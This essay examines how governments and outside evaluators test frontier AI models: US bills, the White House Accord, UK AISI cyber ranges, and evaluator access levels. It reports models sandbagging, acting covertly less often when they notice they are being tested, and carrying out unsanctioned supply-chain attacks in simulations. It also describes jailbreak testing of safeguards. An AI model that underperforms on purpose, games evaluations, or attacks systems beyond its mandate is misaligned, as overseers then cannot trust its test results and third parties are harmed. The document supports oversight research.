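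An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify a developer's safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given the developer a defence if someone sued over injury or damage caused by its AI. Companies might well have sought certification for that protection, but they would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The Attorney General would have had to prevent this by withdrawing approval from bad certifiers.

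### Bills before Congress

No federal law in the United States requires developers to submit models for testing. The executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give agencies early access but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act would create such a testing requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

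The bill would put the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, in charge of reviewing models. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to any model the regulations cover, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, written when Gottheimer announced the bill in September, described this as "full access".

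The agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30. If the invented developer handed over its model on 1 July, the review would end on 31 July, or on 30 August with the extension. If the NSA reached 19 on the hacking exercises and recommended stronger filters, the company could generally release the model only after putting them in place. But if the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

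That last rule protects companies from having a product blocked because the agency never gets round to reviewing it. It also means that the models most likely to escape review are those that take longest to test, and an NSA short of specialists might miss its deadline on the model that worried it most. If the 30 days ran while the company was still sending documents, the company could gain by cooperating slowly, so the regulations would need to start the 30 days only once the agency had everything it had asked for.

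The review would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not a model's tendency to escape its developer's control. Because the review is tied to deployment, it would also come too late to prevent accidents during the developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Gottheimer argues that the government should do this work because outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearance argument seems sound for weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. It is weaker for hacking, since many of the best specialists work in private companies.

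A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, relies on those private specialists. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four other sponsors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and how the companies respond to risks they detect. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Unlike the NSA review, this power could apply before a model was ready for release.

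The two sponsors had published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. It would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A company that failed to comply for 60 days could owe $60 million, as much as the invented developer's maximum European fine. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defined. Such a definition could give an auditor a standard to check against besides the company's own framework.

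For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models, though states could still have regulated models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, it might have blocked Illinois's first audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes.

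Congress is unlikely to pass either bill soon. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

Testing could also inform Congress. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would have set up a federal testing programme partly to give lawmakers "empirical data, lessons, and insights", according to the text reproduced by Congress.wiki. This purpose has received less attention than blocking dangerous releases, but it addresses a problem shared by every other bill, which is that legislators know what the models can do mainly from the companies.

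### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest.

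The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the outsider's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is closer to an audit than to a test. An auditor could do what the Accord asks by confirming that the invented developer's filters block the requests they were designed to block, without testing how well the model can hack when they are off. But the controls are also supposed to monitor a model's capabilities, so a more thorough auditor could reasonably ask, under the same terms, to see every run of the hacking exercises.

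The US AI accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A standard written by a government body would largely avoid that problem.

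The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

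The order of these dates is a little odd, because the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the board may review compliance on the day the standards take effect. At the first meeting, the directors will probably have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them. None of the announced dates is a deadline for finishing or publishing an audit.

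A company that misses the Accord's deadlines or leaves it breaks no law. If it falsely told the public that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. If it withdrew openly, there would probably be nothing to punish. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but they did not commit to supporting any bill.

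### Mandatory or voluntary testing

Opponents' most obvious objection to mandatory testing is delay. A 60-day review is long for companies that may release several models in a year. If a developer substantially modified its model four times a year, the American AI Security Act would put the model under review for 120 days of that year, or 240 if the NSA always took its extension. The developer could do other work during the reviews, and a narrow definition of "substantial" would reduce their number. But the developer might postpone useful changes, including safety improvements, to avoid another review.

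Mandatory testing could also write poor methods into law. Companies and testers can change a voluntary test within days if it measures the wrong thing, while a regulation may take months to amend. Companies that volunteer may also be more helpful. A developer that wants to know what its model can do will show testers which tools work best with it, while one that is only obeying the law may give them the minimum. This seems a better argument for voluntary testing than the one about delay, because a test done with grudging help could give a falsely reassuring result.

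Officials could also abuse a power of approval for political ends. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, as Lau and colleagues recount. A company that had seen this happen to a rival might hesitate to criticise the government while the NSA was reviewing its next model.

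Even honest officials can make mistakes, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the classified threshold for a powerful model and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The American AI Security Act could create a similar problem, since the NSA would help shape the regulations and then judge models under them.

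Trump's objection is economic. In September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Others fear that the United States will lose ground to China. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", but she was objecting to fifty different state laws, and the draft she supported included mandatory audits. Chinese developers also have to pass an assessment before they launch a public service. Competition with China would be a stronger argument against American tests if those tests took much longer than Chinese ones, or if they stopped companies from using new models internally as well as selling them.

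Supporters of mandatory testing reply that voluntary schemes cover only the companies that choose to join. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer credited Anthropic for working with the government after it announced Mythos, but argued that nobody could count on every company doing the same. The lists of signatories support his argument. Amazon and Microsoft joined the 2023 White House pledges but are not among the six companies in the Accord, while Meta signed the Accord after refusing to sign the European Code. Each list leaves out some companies that can afford to train frontier models, and new companies are not required to join any of the schemes.

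Voluntary testing can also put the companies that take part at a disadvantage. A developer that waits a month for testers may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legal duty would make both wait the same time. This partly answers Trump's question, because a company may reasonably ask for a rule it would be reluctant to follow alone.

Developers' freedom to withdraw from a voluntary scheme is a more serious weakness. They have the most reason to leave when a tester finds something alarming just before a big launch, and the testers can ask for more time but cannot require it. A company could also stay in the scheme but give testers less access to its next model, and the public might not notice, especially if the scheme's terms are secret. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House declined to publish its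 voluntary framework for evaluating models.

In May, news broke that the administration was considering oversight of tests before release. The Future of Life Institute's statement, *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), welcomed this as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate". By the end of September, Trump was describing the Accord as "self-policing".

The June export controls are probably the best evidence for both sides of the debate over mandatory testing. They show that an administration may act against a particular company's models with little explanation, which is a good reason not to give it an unrestricted veto. But the administration did this without a mandatory testing law, so keeping tests voluntary did not protect Anthropic. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have protected it better.

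Much of the disagreement is about whether testers should be able to veto a release. A law can require developers to admit testers without making every release wait for the testers' approval. The European Act does roughly this. A company that refuses access risks a fine, and the Commission can order a model off the market only if it has a serious and well-founded concern. Developers are then no longer free to withdraw from testing, and they avoid most of the delay. But people may already be using a dangerous model while the Commission tests it, and if the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

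## How government institutes test models

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models without the powers that EU law gives the European Commission. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Such memoranda state what each side intends to do and usually aren't legally binding. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would share its findings and work with the companies on better tests.

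The agreements remained in place after the administration that made them left office. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the two older agreements "ongoing" under updated terms. But details of the May announcement later disappeared from the department's website, as Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters. Without the terms, an outsider can't tell which models a company has promised to hand over, or how early. The institute said it had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. It's hard to judge from that number how much testing was done, since an evaluation could mean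 an afternoon of questions or two months of attempted hacking.

UK AISI, a directorate of a government department, also relies on consent to test closed models. It tests for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and the strength of safeguards. It can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Tests of closed models can therefore give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, though UK AISI cautioned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

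### From handover to publication

A government test starts when the developer hands over a model. It matters which version the testers get, because companies keep training a model after they first show it to outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one from April 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some people thought the model no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for the early version. They were right about that version, but Anthropic gave its outside partners the stronger one. In the invented example from the earlier sections, an institute might carefully confirm the score of 3 out of 40 on a version the developer was about to replace.

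The testers and the developer then agree on which safeguards to switch off. Tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary user could get out of the product, so the testers need them off to measure the model's underlying abilities. UK AISI often needs both kinds of results, and its published work on GPT-5.5 included separate assessments of hacking skill and of safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May to August 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on which biological requests to refuse. They could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous conversations. OpenAI turned off the system that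 bans suspicious accounts, because it might have banned the testers.

The testers had more help than any real attacker would, which affects how to read the results. They found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. Towards the end of testing, developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that an outsider trying this would probably lose their account before succeeding. That seems reasonable for someone with a single account, but less so for a group that could keep opening new ones.

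To test hacking ability, UK AISI starts with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each exercise has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts were timed working through more than a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest were expert estimates. The institute uses these times to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

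The trend is useful to officials, but the institute is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six every time. The institute had already made the tasks artificially hard by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which restricts how much a model can read, write and try. Without this limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time for them.

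Government institutes give developers feedback in private, often while the test is still running. During the biological work, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the testers attacked them again. This probably improves a product more than a single test at the end would. It also means that by August UK AISI was judging safeguards it had helped to build. The public learned of the institute's favourable opinion from a post on OpenAI's website.

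The last step is publishing the results, which doesn't happen for every test. UK AISI posts many of its results on its blog, sometimes with a technical report. Its American counterpart used to publish results too.

### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, or simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. It represents a company's network, and an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model begins with some access and has to do the rest without human help. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

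The short exercises test one skill at a time, while the range tests whether a model can complete a long series of steps. If a model succeeded at each step 96% of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps in about 27% of its attempts (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). With a 98% success rate at each step, it would finish in about 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a small gain in reliability could double the number of completed attacks.

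In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, a model that scores 3 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and one that scores 6 between about 26% and 88%. Luck alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial machinery, provides stronger evidence that the newer version was better. The earlier version had never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

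The scores also depend on how much the institute was willing to spend. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in the short exercises, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A criminal group with more money might get further. The invented developer's two scores differed for much the same reason, and a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens might have got the same 3 out of 40 as the developer.

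The range was also easier to attack than a real network, because it had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. It said it couldn't be sure about well-defended networks and would have to build harder ranges to find out.

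### The harder range

The hardest of these, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, helped review its defences. The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses for an attacker to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

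On 1 December 2026 the UK's AISI reported that a model had solved its hardened cyber range the first time the institute used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run.

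| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
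| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

UK AISI described the December result as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved it. But some conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, and the network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The institute also made a mistake in setting up the network that gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today.

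I think the comparison between models is more convincing than the absolute result. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently faced the same network and never succeeded, so the simulation's weak points alone can't explain why the two newer models always did.

All of these ranges measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. In September, the AI Security Institute published a test of how GPT-6 Astra behaves without such an instruction. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through a supplier or software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations don't show how often the model would do this for ordinary customers.

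The institute has had an accident of its own, when models behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber tests with live internet access.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

In the United States, a second, more secretive kind of government testing began in 2026. President Trump postponed the May signing of an order on the review of new models because he disliked "certain aspects", according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*. The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary, so developers can release models without taking part.

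Under the order, national security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model crosses the NSA's classified threshold, the government may have it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to anyone outside government. The model then goes first to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, including banks and hospitals, apparently so they can strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar tool. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing these partners.

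The order is narrower than the older agreements. Its classified tests cover hacking, while the Commerce Department's institute has also tested whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons.

US officials finished the testing framework by their deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August they discussed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026), and said they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The officials were also planning a public event to promote the framework.

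Keeping the test questions secret makes sense. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal which kinds of attack worry the government most. But these reasons don't obviously apply to the rest of the framework. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules on who sees the results, what officials may ask for after the 30 days, and whether the company may talk about the outcome.

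The arrangement may also not feel entirely voluntary to the companies. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, although no formal rules governed the release, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. Anthropic was then under the export controls that had forced it to withdraw two models. A company that had just watched this would have reason to feel pressure to accept an invitation to testing.

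### An institute with $10 million and no permanent head

The June order gave the central role to national security agencies, while CAISSI, the institute that had been testing models since 2024, was in trouble. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, reports that the government hired a director for CAISSI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent organisation now runs it as acting director. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began to ask why in August.

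On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies advise companies to assess the risk before starting a run and to keep the records investigators would need. They also ask companies to report incidents and near misses to CAISSI voluntarily. CAISSI may therefore still be learning a good deal about frontier models, even though the public no longer sees its test results.

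Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that the change will let politics influence technical judgements. Officials close to the president could soften or withhold a test result that embarrasses a company he favours or contradicts his view that warnings about AI are a hoax. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. He thinks this leaves too little attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

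Others think closer contact with the White House could help CAISSI, a small team inside the Commerce Department that has no permanent leader and little influence over what the president does about AI. If its staff can take an alarming result straight to the White House, somebody might act on it. Closer contact could also bring more money, which OpenAI too has asked policymakers to provide. Trump has already been taking more direct charge of AI policy. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

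Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, and the request to staff seems to have come later, so the new reporting line probably didn't cause the silence. This complicates the critics' case. But the silence makes the new line more worrying, because without published results outsiders lose the chance to notice that a finding has been toned down, and can't tell political interference from honest testing. An informal arrangement also leaves less of a record, so it would be harder to establish later who saw a result and what they did with it. If CAISI starts publishing again, and includes its methods and unflattering numbers, the optimistic reading will become much easier to believe.

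### Who tests first

The American and British institutes began as partners, agreeing in 2024 to share information, collaborate on technical research and explore staff exchanges. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. In joint tests, each team can catch the other's mistakes, and the developer has to prepare a model for testers only once.

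In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and Reuters carried the report (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

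Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request for a review came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. He called this its policy for "every new frontier model".

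Earlier in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model. De Zoete added that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and could still examine the models that mattered most to the industry's progress. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

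The American reasoning has some merit, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and every extra organisation with access is another place it could leak from. But the flaws are usually in software that Britain uses too. The request also meant that UK AISI, which has the larger budget and the better record of publishing, had to wait for agencies that publish much less. If the American review took most of its 30 days, UK AISI might have had only a few days left before the release, which is little time for testing on a range where a single run can take 40 hours.

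On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. The Reuters version, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to questions. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that UK AISI still gets at least OpenAI's newest models. But the episode exposed a weakness in Britain's position, because British law gave the institute no way to insist on access when the White House asked the companies to wait.

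### What a security clearance adds

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press article what government testing is for if companies also hire outside evaluators. The best answer is that governments know things private testers are not allowed to know.

If a model answers a question about building a nuclear weapon, a physicist at a private firm can check the answer against textbooks. But if the answer includes a detail that appears in no textbook, the physicist can't tell whether the model made it up or worked out something that governments keep secret. Someone with the right security clearance can compare it with the classified design. The developer's own staff usually can't, so a company may sincerely but wrongly report that its model gave no useful help with a weapon.

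Clearances matter less for testing a model's hacking ability, and UK AISI went to a private firm, SpecterOps, for help with Zero Energy. But intelligence agencies can tell testers which weaknesses foreign governments are exploiting and how good those governments already are at hacking. A model that impresses a private tester may add little to what a hostile state can do without it. A private evaluator can employ people with clearances, but a government agency has to approve them and decide what they may see.

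Classified testing also creates a problem for the developer. If the NSA told the invented company that its model had crossed the secret threshold, most of the company's engineers might not be allowed to know which tasks the model had solved. They would have to strengthen their filters without knowing exactly what to block.

The British example suggests that a test can draw on secret knowledge without being entirely secret. The NCSC, which reviewed the security of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and much of what it knows is classified. UK AISI still published the success rates, the cost of each run and its own mistake in setting up the network. The NCSC published advice for British organisations alongside the results, including a recommendation to deal with serious weaknesses within hours instead of days.

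## The access outside evaluators ask for and what they receive

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no classified knowledge to draw on, so their results depend mostly on what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide this access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time to test it. They think that plenty of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, an evaluator who receives the model's internals but must report four days later will hardly be able to use them, and one who has two months but only the public chatbot may lose much of that time to the model's refusals.

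### What a refusal can hide

Suppose an evaluator uses the public product to give the invented developer's model one of the 40 hacking exercises, and gets a refusal. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers. It may also hide the model's inability to do the exercise.

An evaluator can find out why a model fails an exercise by having the developer remove one safeguard at a time. If the model solves the exercise once the filters are off, only the filters were stopping it. If it still refuses, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version succeeds, the model has the skill. The developer's safeguards may still be good enough for ordinary customers, but any claim that the model lacks the skill is false.

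If the helpful-only version tries and fails, the result is still ambiguous. The evaluator may have used poor tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help because a model sometimes writes that it is holding back. Its activations may also show signs of sandbagging that are missing from its written reasoning. The evaluator can also *fine-tune* the model, training it briefly on similar exercises, to bring out a skill that prompting didn't. Inability is therefore the hardest explanation to establish, and a developer whose safety case depends on it has the most reason to offer deep access.

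### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought, and a switch for the filters | The model's standing instructions and tools, the dangerous topics in its training data, the developer's statements about its own tests, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
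| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its tests, and the settings of the product | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | White-box access: activations, other internal values, and training towards a goal the evaluator sets | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 working days |

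Even AL1 (black-box access) offers much more than a customer gets. Access to a helpful-only model with its filters off still counts as black-box, because the evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs. That is enough to distinguish the effects of a filter from those of refusal training.

AL2 adds ways to find rare behaviour. Suppose the model writes a particular piece of working attack code once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the 1 in 1,000 figure directly, by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of the code. This only works for code the evaluator already has, so fine-tuning is better suited to revealing attacks that nobody thought of.

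The information provided at each level would also affect whether the evaluator learns about the missing 19. At AL1 the developer has to make statements about its own test runs, including any conflicting results, so the evaluator would learn of the second run unless the company dishonestly left it out. At AL2 the evaluator would see how the company ran the test that gave 3, and might notice that the tools were poor. At AL3 the evaluator would get the full reports and transcripts, so the company would have to withhold documents to hide the 19.

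Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for models with a significant jump in ability. AL3 might suit a larger jump, when the decision to release depends on the results. They also offer an interpretation of "appropriate" access in the European Code of Practice, matching AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. A company that wanted to give less access could argue that a lower level was enough for its model.

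They consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers and AL3 more speculative. When they wrote in January 2026, the evidence that white-box methods uncover more came from models whose weights anyone could download, and no outside evaluator had tried the methods on a closed model.

### The argument for white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, argued that black-box tests were becoming unreliable for this purpose. Its paper with the auditing institute AVERI, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), is mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

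Some models write in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test, and an evaluator who can read it can count how often this happens. To find out whether these passages affect behavior, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed the passages, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different runs, but in both, o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning contained more of these passages. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can at best read a chain of thought, and can't edit it.

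A model may also notice that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with probes, which are small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. It found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An evaluator who relied on the chain of thought would have had only the lower figure. Anthropic also used a technique called *steering* to suppress the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

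Apollo Research asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants developers that use steering in their own tests to let outside evaluators use it. In general, it says outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

Apollo would benefit from this, since its business is testing models. But the figures it cites come from developers or from joint work with one, and it would be strange for a company to rely on a method in its own safety tests and then call it unnecessary for others. Parity also lets evaluators make specific requests, because companies describe many of their methods in system cards. However, a company that had to share every method it used might use fewer of them, or stop describing them. The evidence is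 also stronger for some requests than for others. The o3 experiment shows that editing a model's reasoning can change its behaviour, while a probe measures what a model has detected only indirectly and can be wrong.

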